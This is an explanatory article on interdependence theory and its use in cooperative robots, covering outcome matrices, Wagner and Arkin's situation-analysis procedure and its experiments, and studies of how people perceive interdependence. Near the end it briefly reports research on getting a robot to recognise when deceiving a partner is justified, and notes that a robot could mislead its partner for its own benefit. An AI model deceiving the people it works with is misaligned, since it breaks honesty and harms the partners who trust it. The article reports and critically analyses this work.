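# Modelling a partner's outcomes in cooperative artificial agents: the use of interdependence theory

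## Interdependence theory and the outcome matrix

Interdependence theory is a social psychology theory about how people affect each other's gains and losses when they interact. The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley introduced it in 1959. They described an interaction using a table with one entry for each combination of actions the two people might take. They later added an account of how people rework this table before acting on it, since someone who cares about a friend also considers the friend's losses.

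Designers of artificial agents (robots or programs that choose actions) took up these ideas about half a century later. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, imagine a toxic spill with injured victims. A person steers one robot to rescue the victims while a second, autonomous robot cleans up the hazards. Each robot can do its own job with some chemicals, but others must be cleaned off the victims before anyone can move them, and then the work succeeds only if both robots take part. The autonomous robot should act differently in the two cases, so it needs some representation of how its actions combine with its partner's. "Partner" here means the other party, human or artificial, whether or not the two get along.

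### Three books

Kelley took his doctorate at a research centre that had been headed by the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who treated behaviour as a function of the person and the environment. Interdependence theorists extend this to two people and write I = f(S, A, B): an interaction I depends on the situation S and on both persons, A and B. The same couple will behave differently over a restaurant bill than over a chessboard, and another couple will handle the same bill differently. In *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction*, Wagner distinguishes the abstract situation from the concrete interaction. He treats the prisoner's dilemma as a single situation that occurs both in bank robberies and in the trenches of the First World War.

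Thibaut and Kelley's first book, *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), made the table of outcomes its main tool and added standards, called comparison levels, by which people judge whether an outcome is good enough. Machia, in her *Introduction* to a recent volume on close relationships, quotes the book's opening lines, in which Thibaut and Kelley propose to start from "relatively simple assumptions" and add others only as they need them. *Interpersonal Relations* (1978) gave the theory its formal shape. It contained a method for splitting a table into the parts that each person controls, and it distinguished the situation people face from the situation as they see it after weighing it. Kelley applied that distinction to couples in *Personal Relationships* (1979). He and five other psychologists then wrote *An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations* (2003), which works through 21 types of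 situation and takes account of how a situation unfolds over time and how much each person knows about it, both of which a single table leaves out.

### Outcomes, and two games

An outcome is what one party gains minus what it loses from a pair of actions, written as a number. Griffin's textbook chapter *Social Exchange Theory* works one out for Perry Smith, who murdered a Kansas family with Dick Hickock in 1959. Smith might give a life sentence +14 for escaping the gallows, having some human contact and keeping a chance of parole, then subtract 11 for the lost freedom, the boredom and the fear of other prisoners, which leaves an outcome of +3. Griffin made these figures up, but researchers can also ask people for ratings. Kelley had couples imagine a shared apartment that needed cleaning and rate how satisfied they would feel if both cleaned, if only one of them did, or if neither did. In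 an illustration from *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983), the woman rates cleaning together at +5 and leaving the place dirty at −5, while the man rates her cleaning alone at +8 and his cleaning alone at −6.

An outcome matrix is a table that gives both parties' outcomes for every pair of actions. Game theorists call it a payoff matrix. Two examples appear throughout. In each cell, the first number is the agent's outcome and the second is the partner's.

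The first is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the agent more either way, and the same is true for the partner. So if each considers only its own outcome, both defect and get 1, when they could each have got 3 by cooperating.

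The second is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together but either can catch a hare alone:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither player gains by letting the other down, but each may doubt that the other will hunt stag. If the agent thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability p, then hunting stag is worth 5p on average and hunting hare is worth 3 for certain. Stag is the better choice only when p is above 0.6.

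### From the given situation to the effective one

Griffin reports that people who play these games for points, jelly beans or money keep acting against what an outsider would call their own interest, usually by being generous. Thibaut and Kelley attributed this to players responding to a different table of outcomes from the one the experimenter gave them.

The given situation is the outcome matrix that the environment sets, before either party weighs the outcomes. A transformation is a rule that changes these outcomes, and the effective situation is the resulting matrix, on which a party acts. Kelley wrote of a "transformation of motivation". As Borden quotes him, a person may at first respond only to what an event means for himself, but once he is aware of what it means for others, he judges it partly by its meaning for them.

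The simplest case to do by hand is a party that adds the partner's outcome to its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes 3 + 3 = 6. Cooperating with a defector becomes 0 + 5 = 5, defecting on a cooperator becomes 5 + 0 = 5, and mutual defection becomes 1 + 1 = 2. The agent's effective outcomes are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 6 | 5 |
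| **Agent defects** | 5 | 2 |

Cooperation now yields 6 rather than 5 if the partner cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the partner defects. The dilemma disappears even though the environment is unchanged. Griffin applies the same rule to his two prisoners, who can confess or stay silent, and silence becomes the better choice for both.

Other rules lead to different choices. A competitive party, who cares about the difference between the two outcomes, has even more reason to defect, because defecting on a cooperator puts it 5 ahead while mutual cooperation leaves the two level. A party who cares only about equal outcomes, however good or bad, will try to match the partner's choice. Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for how much weight a person usually gives to the other's outcome.

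Adding the outcomes works less well in the stag hunt. Hunting stag together becomes 10, hunting hare together becomes 6, and a mismatch gives 3 whichever player hunts stag. Stag is still the better choice only if the partner is likely enough to hunt stag too. The required probability drops from 0.6 to 0.3, which helps, but an agent that cares fully about its partner still has to predict what the partner will do. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict another's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. A hunter uses it when she reasons that her partner has seen fresh tracks, wants the meat and will therefore go after the stag.

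The arithmetic can also depend on the exact values in the matrix, not just their order. Wagner and Arkin remark that the exact values often matter less than how one cell compares with another. That holds for an agent that considers only its own outcome and either knows what its partner will do or, as in the prisoner's dilemma, has one action that gives it a better outcome whatever the partner does. A stag hunter unsure of its partner needs the values themselves, because the threshold of 0.6 comes from comparing 5p with 3. An agent that adds two parties' outcomes must also have both in the same units. If the partner's outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma were recorded on a scale ten times smaller, cooperating with a cooperating partner would total 3.3 and defecting would total 5, so the agent would defect only because of the choice of scale.

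Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it try actions, giving it a number called a reward, and shifting it towards the actions that raise its total reward over time. For such a program, the reward serves as the outcome in the matrix. A designer who adds the partner's reward to the program's own has written a transformation by hand.

### How the theory differs from game theory

Thibaut and Kelley took their matrix from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, but according to Griffin they disliked the adversarial tone of the word "game" and preferred "interdependence". Wagner draws a sharper contrast, writing that game theorists assume that both parties maximise their own outcomes, that both know the whole game, including each other's payoffs, and that the payoffs stay fixed. With those assumptions they can look for an equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither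 party would gain by changing alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection. The stag hunt has two in which each hunter settles on a single action, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. In Wagner's view, interdependence theory makes none of these assumptions and is not suited to finding equilibria.

Each of the three contrasts is softer than that.

A game theorist can let payoffs stand for anything a player cares about, including the other player's welfare, and so would treat the effective matrix as the game. Accounts of interdependence theory disagree about whether people maximise. Griffin says Thibaut and Kelley retain the principle that people seek rewards and avoid costs, whereas Wagner and Arkin report that Kelley denied the theory presumes this. The two accounts can be reconciled. People need not maximise their given outcomes, but a transformation explains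 a choice only if they then tend to pick what looks better in the effective matrix. Interdependence theorists' real contribution is to consider both the given matrix and the effective one.

Wagner acknowledges that game theorists have methods for handling uncertainty, such as Bayesian games, in which players assign probabilities to what they do not know. Griffin presents Thibaut and Kelley as optimists who thought that people could realistically grasp the outcomes open to both sides. The later *Atlas* treats information as varying from one situation to the next, which is a more useful starting point for a robot that has just met its partner.

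Game theorists and interdependence theorists differ over equilibrium mostly because they are interested in different questions. One can look for an equilibrium in an effective matrix, and if both parties in the prisoner's dilemma each add the other's outcomes to their own, there is exactly one, mutual cooperation. But interdependence theorists want to know what kind of situation two people are in and what each will make of it. The game to be solved is not settled until the second question is answered.

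### The "outcome maximiser" objection

According to Wagner and Arkin, critics say that interdependence theory ignores non-economic parts of life, such as altruism, and treats people as rational maximisers of outcomes. Kelley answered in 1979 that a description of someone's outcomes can include non-economic concerns, and that the theory does not assume that people are rational or that they maximise their outcomes.

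Transformations can easily explain altruism, but they can also explain almost any other choice. If a woman cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the explanation is that she added her partner's outcome to her own. If she defects, she considered only her own outcome or wanted to do better than her partner. If she alternates, she was following a norm of taking turns. Since some transformation would explain any choice she might make, no single choice can count against the theory. Griffin asks his students whether the transformations are testable refinements or "just shotgun attempts to salvage faulty hypotheses", and leaves them to decide.

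Kelley's reply creates a second difficulty for anyone building an agent. It puts concern for others into the outcomes themselves, while the idea of transformation puts it into the rule that reworks them. An agent that combines the two can count the same gain twice. Suppose a human partner in the prisoner's dilemma cares about the agent as much as about herself. Asked how satisfied she would be, she answers 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if only one party defects, and 2 if both do. An agent built to be considerate adds these ratings to its own given outcomes. If she cooperates, it calculates that cooperating is worth 3 + 6 = 9 and defecting is worth 5 + 5 = 10. It therefore defects, because her answer already included the agent's own gain and the agent has added that gain again. An agent could make the same mistake with answers to Kelley's question about the apartment, since a person's expected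 satisfaction with cleaning may already include pleasure at sparing the other the work.

Researchers can make the theory testable by giving up some of this freedom. They have to define the given outcomes independently of the choice they want to explain, for example in money, points or minutes of work, and then hold the rule constant across situations. Someone who adds her partner's outcomes to her own will give up 1 point so that her partner gains 2, but will refuse to give up 2 so that her partner gains 1. In the stag hunt she will hunt hare if she is sure her partner will. If she cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma but then refuses to give up 1 point so that her partner gains 2, she was not adding outcomes. Kelley himself treated this constancy as a claim about people, which could turn out false. In a passage that Borden quotes, he ties the causal importance of people's transformational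 tendencies to how far those are "stable over time and general across situations".

Early evidence for transformations was thin. Borden observed in 1983 that the few existing data came from responses to invented vignettes. To improve on this, he gave 17 married and 15 unmarried cohabiting couples a questionnaire about doing various activities with and without their partners. He reported strong evidence that transformations matter in intimate relationships, but conceded that his measures were uncertain. Such ratings can show that company changes how much people like doing something, but they do not establish whether a person carries one stable rule into a new situation.

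Machia attributes part of the theory's long life to how little its founders built into it, and observes that its core has not changed since 1959. The matrix and the transformation are probably best understood as a language for stating hypotheses, such as that a person adds her partner's outcomes to her own, or that a situation gives her an outcome of 3 and not 4. These hypotheses can be wrong, even if a sceptic could take the unchanged core as a sign that no evidence could ever have refuted it. Identifying an artificial agent's own rule is hardly a problem, because a designer chooses the rule and can read it in the code. Modelling the human is harder, because the agent has to guess both her given outcomes and her rule, and many pairs of guesses fit the same behaviour. A partner who cooperates may be adding the agent's outcome to her own, or she may simply dislike defecting, in which case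 the agent had her given outcomes wrong.

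## Measuring dependence and choosing behaviour from it

An agent's outcome matrix contains its own outcomes and its partner's, which makes eight numbers if each party has two actions. Kelley and Thibaut worked out how to condense these numbers into a few measurements, chiefly how much each party's outcomes depend on the other and how far their interests agree. In 2008 Wagner and Arkin built a procedure for robots based on these measurements. The robot measures its situation, uses the result to pick a transformation of the matrix, and then chooses an action from the resulting effective matrix.

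### Three kinds of control

An agent's outcomes can vary with its own action, its partner's action, and the particular combination of the two, and simple averages separate these three effects.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent gets 3 or 0 when it cooperates, an average of 1.5, and 5 or 1 when it defects, an average of 3. Own control (BC) is the difference between these averages, 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. It is negative because the agent does better on average with the second action in the table, defecting. Partner control (PC) compares the columns in the same way. The agent averages 4 when the partner cooperates and 0.5 when the partner defects, so PC is 3.5. The partner's choice therefore affects the agent's outcomes more than twice as much as the agent's own choice does. Joint control (JC) compares the two diagonals. The agent averages 2 when both parties choose the same action and 2.5 when they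 choose different ones, so JC is −0.5.

| | Own control (BC) | Partner control (PC) | Joint control (JC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| **Stag hunt** | 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 |

This decomposition loses no information, because each cell equals the average of all four outcomes plus or minus half of each kind of control. In the prisoner's dilemma the average is 2.25, and an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 2.25 + 0.75 + 1.75 + 0.25 = 5.

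Joint control is much larger in the stag hunt, because a hunter cares a lot whether the partner makes the same choice. Sometimes joint control is the only kind present. *Entry #3*, a chapter of the *Atlas* (Kelley, Holmes and colleagues, 2009), gives the example of two friends who agree to meet for dinner. Neither friend minds what either of them does, so long as their actions fit together.

The abbreviations can mislead readers who go back to the psychology. Borden reports that Kelley and Thibaut called the three components reflexive control, fate control and behavior control, so their "BC" refers to joint control, while in the robotics papers it refers to own control.

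### Dependence and correspondence

The degree of dependence is the share of the variation in a party's outcomes that is not due to its own action alone:

dependence = (PC² + JC²) / (BC² + PC² + JC²)

For the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives (12.25 + 0.25) / (2.25 + 12.25 + 0.25) = 12.5 / 14.75, or about 0.85. For the stag hunt, it gives 12.5 / 12.75, or about 0.98. A value of 0 means that the partner's choice makes no difference to the party, and a value of 1 means that the party's own choice makes no difference on average. The formula squares the terms because the variance of the four outcomes is exactly a quarter of BC² + PC² + JC², so the result is the share of the variance that involves the partner's choice.

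Each party has its own degree of dependence. Correspondence describes the two together. With R for the robot and H for the human partner, the formula is:

correspondence = 2(BC_R·PC_H + PC_R·BC_H + JC_R·JC_H) / (BC_R² + PC_R² + JC_R² + BC_H² + PC_H² + JC_H²)

The first product multiplies the effect of the robot's choice on the robot (BC_R) by the effect of that choice on the human (PC_H). If the two have the same sign, a choice that benefits the robot also benefits the human. The second product does the same for the human's choice, and the third compares the two parties' preferences about the combination of their choices.

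In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gains 1.5 on average and lowers its partner's outcome by 3.5. The first two products are each −1.5 × 3.5 = −5.25, and the third is −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25. Doubling their sum, −10.25, and dividing by 29.5 gives a correspondence of about −0.69, so the agents' interests are largely opposed, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the stag hunt, the products are −1.25, −1.25 and 6.25, and the correspondence is 7.5 / 25.5, or about 0.29. A hunter who goes after hares still does slightly better on average and leaves the other worse off, but their shared interest in matching choices outweighs this.

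In real couples, one partner can depend more on the other. Borden's example is a couple with a dirty apartment, whose ratings give a correspondence of 0.16 and a dependence of about 0.76 for the man and about 0.64 for the woman. His satisfaction depends heavily on whether she cleans, while she has somewhat more control over her own satisfaction.

Borden also remarks that the index resembles a correlation coefficient. It equals the correlation between the two parties' outcomes when those outcomes vary equally, and otherwise it lies closer to zero. The index also depends on the units in which outcomes are measured. If the partner's outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma were ten times smaller, the index would change from −0.69 to −0.14 but keep its sign.

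Dependence and correspondence do not measure how much is at stake. Multiplying every outcome by a thousand, or subtracting a hundred from each, changes neither value. A dispute over a few coins can therefore have the same dependence and correspondence as a decision about who gets rescued.

### Interdependence space

Kelley and Thibaut used these measurements as coordinates to locate every situation in what they called interdependence space, which has four dimensions. The first two are dependence and correspondence. The third is the basis of control, which runs from exchange to coordination. A buyer and a seller exchange, since each controls something the other wants. Two rescuers coordinate when a victim is too heavy for either to carry alone. The fourth dimension is symmetry, or how evenly the two parties depend on each other. It is 0 when they depend on each other equally, as in both games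 above, and approaches −1 or +1 as one party gains all the power over the other.

The formulas for dependence and correspondence come from Kelley and Thibaut, and Wagner and Arkin devised those for basis of control and symmetry. All four properties are calculated from the numbers in a matrix, and empirical research would be needed to determine whether people notice the same features when they assess a situation.

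### From matrix to action

Wagner and Arkin's robot works through six steps, which are easiest to follow in their toxic spill example. The autonomous robot and the human steering the other robot each choose between rescuing a victim and cleaning up a hazard. In the dependent version, where the victims need cleaning first, the autonomous robot and the human achieve something only if they choose the same job. The autonomous robot values cleaning at the number of hazards and rescuing at half the number of victims. The human values rescuing at the number of victims and cleaning at half the number of hazards.

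The robot starts by building the matrix. With four victims and three hazards it looks like this, with the robot's outcome first:

| | Human rescues | Human cleans |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot rescues** | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot cleans** | 0, 0 | 3, 1.5 |

Next the robot splits the matrix into the three kinds of control. Its own control and partner control are both −0.5 and its joint control is 2.5, while the human's figures are 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75. From these it computes the location, with a dependence of about 0.96 for itself and a correspondence of about 0.65. The robot then looks up a transformation for that location. The rule has three branches:

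- If the robot's dependence is below 0.75, it leaves its outcomes as they are and goes for the best one.
- If its dependence is 0.75 or more and correspondence is above 0, it adds the partner's outcomes to its own.
- If its dependence is 0.75 or more and correspondence is 0 or below, it takes the safest action, meaning the one whose worst outcome is least bad.

Here the second branch applies, so the robot adds the human's outcomes to its own. In the effective matrix, rescuing together is worth 2 + 4 = 6 and cleaning together is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so in the final step the robot chooses to rescue. If it had considered only its own outcomes, it would have chosen to clean, hoping to get 3. The human, who prefers to rescue, would have gone to the victims, and both would have got nothing.

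*A Framework for Situation-based Social Interaction* (Wagner and Arkin, 2006), an earlier version of the work, defines "going for the best one" as choosing the action with the greatest potential outcome. The robot finds the largest outcome it could get in the matrix and chooses that row, as though the partner were certain to choose the action that produces it.

### Where the rule came from

The three branches come from Wagner and Arkin's experiments and are not part of interdependence theory. They filled matrices with random numbers between 0 and 24 until they had 1,000 in each of the three regions. In every matrix, they tried nine transformations against a simulated partner that always sought its own best outcome. The table gives the robot's average outcome in the original matrix for six of the nine transformations.

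| What the robot aims for | Low dependence | High dependence, correspondence 0 or below | High dependence, correspondence above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own outcome | **13.47 ± 0.46** | 14.27 ± 0.41 | 15.01 ± 0.39 |
| The partner's outcome | 11.67 ± 0.43 | 7.80 ± 0.37 | 15.10 ± 0.36 |
| The sum of both | 12.90 ± 0.43 | 13.40 ± 0.42 | **16.03 ± 0.34** |
| The largest lead over the partner | 11.41 ± 0.46 | 9.93 ± 0.47 | 10.41 ± 0.43 |
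| The smallest gap between them | 12.08 ± 0.42 | 12.10 ± 0.41 | 12.48 ± 0.43 |
| The safest outcome | 13.08 ± 0.41 | **14.79 ± 0.37** | 14.82 ± 0.38 |

The other three transformations have the robot minimise its own outcome, its partner's or their sum, and none of them came first in any situation. But when interests were opposed, a robot that tried to minimise its partner's outcome averaged 12.94, compared with 7.80 when it tried to help.

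The transformation with the best result in each column became the rule, but only one clearly beat the alternatives. When dependence is high and interests agree, adding the outcomes beats every alternative by a margin wider than the confidence intervals. In the other two columns, the winner's confidence interval overlaps the runner-up's. At low dependence, for example, the interval for the robot's outcome is 13.01 to 13.93 when it pursues its own outcome and 12.67 to 13.49 when it plays safe. The transformations could still differ despite this overlap. Wagner and Arkin tried all of them on the same matrices and could have compared them matrix by matrix, but they did not report that comparison. Two of the three branches therefore rest on differences that might be due to chance.

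### The simulated rescue

Wagner and Arkin first tried the procedure in a simulator, with victims and hazards scattered over a disaster area. The autonomous robot either used the procedure or always chose the best outcome for itself, and the victims either did or did not need cleaning first. Wagner and Arkin ran 30 trials in each of these four conditions, with a random number of victims and hazards in each trial.

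When the jobs were independent, the procedure made no difference. Over the 30 trials, the human-operated robot fetched 30 victims and the autonomous robot fetched 30 hazards. When the jobs were dependent, the pair could make at most one successful retrieval per trial. They rescued 8 victims and cleaned 4 hazards when the autonomous robot considered only its own outcomes. With the procedure, they rescued 18 victims and cleaned 4 hazards, so they succeeded in 22 trials instead of 12, and their combined outcome rose from 173 to 282.

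As in the example above, adding the two partners' outcomes together leads the robot to join the human in rescuing when there are somewhat more victims than hazards. This explains the gain and is consistent with all ten extra successes being rescues. The same arithmetic explains the eight trials that still failed. With four victims and five hazards, cleaning together is worth 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 in the effective matrix and rescuing together is worth 2 + 4 = 6, so the robot cleans. It gives full weight to the human's outcomes but does not predict what the human will do. The human still goes to the victims, because 4 is more than 2.5, and again both end up with nothing.

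Two features of the set-up made the task easier than it sounds. Wagner steered the "human" robot and always followed the fixed rule of going for its own best outcome, so the experiment involved no free human choice. The experimenters also told the robot which form of matrix to use. That form already had dependence built in, so the robot only had to count victims and hazards to compute a high dependence. In a real spill, the hard part would be finding out that the victims need cleaning first.

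### A hundred thousand random matrices

The second experiment dropped the disaster area and presented the robot with bare matrices of random numbers. Wagner and Arkin carried out 100 runs of 1,000 matrices each, again with a partner that always went for its own best outcome. Wagner (2009), in *The Role of Trust and Relationships in Human-Robot Social Interaction*, his dissertation, reports the same experiment. The robot's average totals per run were:

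| Strategy | Robot's total |
|---|---|
| Knowing the partner's action in advance | 15,464 |
| Situation analysis | 14,330 |
| Always its own outcome | 13,891 |
| Always the safest outcome | 13,807 |
| Always the sum of both | 13,698 |
| Always the smallest gap | 12,035 |

The procedure beat a robot that always pursued its own outcome by 439, or about 3.2 per cent. This is a little over a quarter of the gain from knowing what the partner will do. The difference was statistically significant, as one might expect with 100,000 matrices. Wagner and Arkin's 2006 version, which used different thresholds and chose only between pursuing the best outcome and playing safe, gained less than 1 per cent (9,051 against 8,992).

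The gain is weaker evidence for the value of measuring dependence than it seems, because the comparison strategy is a weak one. A robot using that strategy chooses the row with the largest number in its matrix and ignores the other number in that row. Choosing the row with the higher average would work better and needs no information about the partner. The computer drew the two parties' outcomes independently, so over many matrices the partner picks each column half the time, regardless of what the robot would gain there. If the random numbers were whole numbers from 0 to 23, a range that fits the published maximum, a robot using row averages would score about 14,300 per run on average, nearly the same as the full procedure. Wagner and Arkin did not include this strategy among their controls, so the experiment cannot show that locating the situation gives a robot any advantage over averaging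 its own outcomes.

Wagner and Arkin tested the rule on new matrices, but these came from the same kind of random process as those they had used to choose the rule, and the partner behaved the same way in both. A rule chosen for earning the most under these conditions should do well in such a test. Real situations, however, are not spread evenly over all possible matrices. Colleagues, drivers at a junction, and patients with their carers meet the same few patterns repeatedly, and a rule that is best on average over random matrices may be a poor one for those patterns.

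Wagner and Arkin write that the procedure is valuable because it "knows nothing of its interactive partner". This is true of the robot's calculation, but the rule includes a guess about the partner, because they chose every branch by playing against one type. The robot could have done far better with that partner. The matrix contains the partner's outcomes, so a robot that knew its partner always pursues the largest of them could look up the partner's next action and collect the full 15,464. Wagner and Arkin expected large gains from adding information about the particular partner, and left that for later work.

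### Cooperation or prudence

The two running games show how the rule affects a partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, dependence is 0.85 and correspondence is −0.69, so the robot chooses the action with the better guaranteed outcome. Defecting guarantees it at least 1, while cooperating could leave it with 0, so it defects, just as it would if it considered only its own outcomes. Two such robots would get 1 each instead of the 3 each from cooperating. If the partner is a person who adds the robot's outcomes to her own when choosing, she cooperates and gets 0, while the robot gets 5.

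In the stag hunt, correspondence is 0.29, so the robot maximises the sum of both hunters' outcomes and hunts the stag, since a joint hunt yields a total of 10. If the stag is worth 4 to each hunter instead of 5, the agent's own control becomes −1 and its partner control and joint control both become 2. The three products in the correspondence formula are then −2, −2 and 4, which sum to 0, so the robot switches to the safest action and catches a hare. Both hunters would still gain by taking the stag together. The partner that Wagner and Arkin assumed would still hunt the stag, because 4 is the largest number in its matrix, and would get nothing.

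The switch has little to do with the actual risk. With a prize of 4, hunting the stag is the better choice if the hunter thinks the partner is at least 75 per cent likely to join in, compared with 60 per cent when the prize is 5. A sensible hunter would therefore become gradually more cautious as the prize fell. Under the rule, the robot hunts the stag at a prize of 4.1 and refuses at 4.0, however likely its partner is to join in.

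The branch for low dependence can harm a partner who depends on the robot far more than the robot depends on the partner. Wagner and Arkin justify the branch by saying that the robot's choice will not greatly affect its partner when interdependence is low, but the robot checks only how far its own outcomes depend on the partner. For example, a hospital robot might get 2 for taking the short corridor and 1 for taking the long one, whatever anyone else does, while a nurse on the long corridor gains 10 if the robot passes her ward and nothing otherwise. The robot's dependence is 0, so it takes the short corridor, and the nurse misses out on 10 so that the robot can gain 1 more. The symmetry measurement would have revealed this imbalance, since it takes its extreme value of +1 here, but Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that they did not use symmetry to choose behaviour.

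The procedure therefore looks more like prudent self-interest than cooperation. Kelley introduced transformations to describe people who come to care what happens to someone else. Wagner and Arkin's robot adds its partner's outcomes to its own only where doing so earned the robot more, and in their experiment with random matrices they report totals only for the robot. When the two agents' interests agree, the partner's gains help the robot predict where the partner is heading, and the robot will often meet it there. This benefited the ten additional victims saved in the rescue. But the robot ignores the partner's outcomes when considering them would reduce its own.

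The designer decides what counts as the robot's outcome, so a rescue robot whose outcomes include the welfare of victims can pursue only its own outcomes without being selfish towards the victims. This does not help the partner, whose outcomes in the matrix are separate from the robot's. A designer who wanted the robot to look after both parties could keep the same procedure but fill in the table of transformations again, choosing the entry that gives the highest combined outcome for the two. Wagner and Arkin did not try this, and the chosen entries might well differ from theirs, especially in situations like the prisoner's dilemma.

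### What later work kept

Its authors presented this early procedure as a start, meant to introduce roboticists to interdependence theory. They acknowledged that they had assumed an accurate matrix, set aside uncertainty and not tried different kinds of partner. The representation lasted, and in his dissertation Wagner tackled the problem of obtaining the matrix by having the robot learn a model of each partner. He also used dependence and correspondence to describe whole relationships, following a chart by Kelley and Thibaut. The chart places close friends as highly dependent on each other with matching interests, personal enemies as having conflicting interests, and casual acquaintances as hardly dependent on each other.

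Wagner then used the outcome matrix to work out conditions under which a situation calls for trust, and a measure of how much. In a game where an investor hands money to a trustee, the measure rises with the chance that the trustee will keep the money and with the size of the investor's possible loss. Wagner and Arkin (2011) continued this work on trust, using outcome matrices to represent what the robot and the human each stand to gain. Wagner and Arkin (2009) looked for an algorithm that would let a robot recognise situations that justify deceiving someone. A robot that can work out what its partner stands to gain can also use that knowledge to mislead the partner for its own benefit.

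A decade later, *Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) observed that roboticists and game theorists had been developing theories of trust in relative isolation for more than thirty years, and used interdependence to connect them. Interdependence suits the study of trust because a party needs to trust its partner only when its outcomes depend on what the partner does, and Kelley and Thibaut's decomposition measures that dependence.

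## How people perceive the situation and each other's outcomes

Wagner and Arkin's robot computed dependence and correspondence from a matrix whose form its designers had supplied. The person working beside it must instead judge the situation from her partner's manner, her memory of similar occasions and a rough idea of what each of them wants, and her judgement may be wrong. Misreading a situation is different from transforming it. Suppose defecting would give her 5 and cooperating would give her 3. She has transformed the situation if she knows this and cooperates anyway, but has misread it if she thinks defecting would give her 2.

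Psychologists disagree about how people mentally represent a situation. Some think people place it on a few continuous scales, such as how much conflict it contains. Others think people picture it as one of a handful of simple games.

### Judging dependence, conflict and power

In 2016 the psychologist Daniel Balliet and two colleagues gave the first view an evolutionary basis, which they called functional interdependence theory. Human ancestors hunted, shared food and raised children in very different surroundings, but some features of these tasks recurred everywhere. For example, two people drinking from a large lake don't affect each other until predators arrive, when each needs the other to keep watch while they drink. People who noticed such differences would have chosen better partners and lost less to cheats. They argue that natural selection therefore gave humans specialised mechanisms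 for judging mutual dependence, conflict, power and the need to coordinate. Since people can't see outcomes directly, these mechanisms must rely on cues such as posture and facial expression.

Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *How Do People Think About Interdependence?*, tested whether people describe situations in terms of the dimensions in interdependence theory. They began with six dimensions. Four came from Kelley and Thibaut's original analysis, and the other two, from the later *Atlas*, were how far the present interaction affects future ones and how much each party knows about what the other wants. They wrote 242 statements, which ten experts helped them cut to 72. Over four rounds, almost 1,200 people online described a recent situation they had been in with others and rated how well the statements fitted it. The resulting Situational Interdependence Scale has 30 statements,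 six for each of five dimensions: mutual dependence, power, conflict, future interdependence and information certainty. A typical item for low conflict is "We can both obtain our preferred outcomes."

Coordination dropped out during this process. People who agreed with statements describing a strong need to coordinate also tended to agree with statements describing none. The wording may be the cause, since the experts had trouble classifying these items too. But coordination depends on joint control, a part of the matrix that accounts for much of the difference between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. If people have trouble perceiving joint control, and not just describing it, they could easily mistake one game for the other.

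The ratings therefore recovered three of the four dimensions in functional interdependence theory, and Columbus and Molho's later review, *Subjective interdependence and prosocial behaviour*, lists only those three. Gerpott and colleagues also predicted from the theory that a cue to one dimension would not affect ratings of the others. They asked 177 people to imagine an interaction. As predicted, crossed arms raised ratings of conflict, and standing instead of sitting raised ratings of power, but standing also raised ratings of information certainty. These results are consistent with the idea that people infer the dimensions from cues. They provide little evidence about whether this ability evolved, because someone who had learned as a child what crossed arms mean would answer in the same way.

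### How well the ratings track a game

Gerpott and colleagues had two kinds of evidence that people's ratings of a situation reflect more than their own perception. In one study, 514 participants described situations that were low or high on an assigned dimension, and six trained raters read the descriptions. On the assigned dimensions, the raters' scores correlated with the participants' at between 0.66 and 0.81. These correlations are high, but the raters knew only what the participants had chosen to write, so a participant who misunderstood her own situation would have passed the misunderstanding on to them.

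The other test used games with known outcomes. Each of 280 people played one of two games with lottery tickets. In the dictator game, the participant had 100 tickets and could give any number to someone who had no choice to make, and each ticket doubled in value when given. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players had 100 tickets and could give in the same way. Everyone had to answer questions about the rules correctly before choosing. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

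| | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Mutual dependence** | 3.64 | 4.32 |
| **Conflict** | 3.25 | 2.66 |
| **Own power** | 4.45 | 2.96 |

All three differences were in the direction Gerpott and colleagues had predicted, but the ratings themselves are harder to reconcile with the formal measures. A dictator's outcome does not depend on the other person, so her degree of dependence is 0, yet dictators rated mutual dependence above the midpoint of 3. They may have been thinking of the other person's dependence on them. The conflict ratings are more puzzling. A player who gives everything away loses 100 tickets and the other player gains 200, so correspondence is 2(−100 × 200) / (100² + 200²) = −0.8 in both the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. Participants nevertheless saw more conflict in the dictator game, and rather little in the prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps they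 noticed that two generous players end up with 200 tickets each instead of 100. An agent that relied on the correspondence formula would expect people to see far more conflict in a prisoner's dilemma than these participants reported.

The amount of conflict participants saw was the best predictor of how much they gave. The five dimensions accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in giving. A rival list of eight features that people notice in any situation, social or not, including duty, deception and the chance of romance, accounted for 11 per cent. The five-dimension scale had an advantage in this comparison because it was written to describe exactly this kind of task. Participants also filled in the scale after they had chosen, so some who had kept their tickets may have found conflict in the game to justify their choice.

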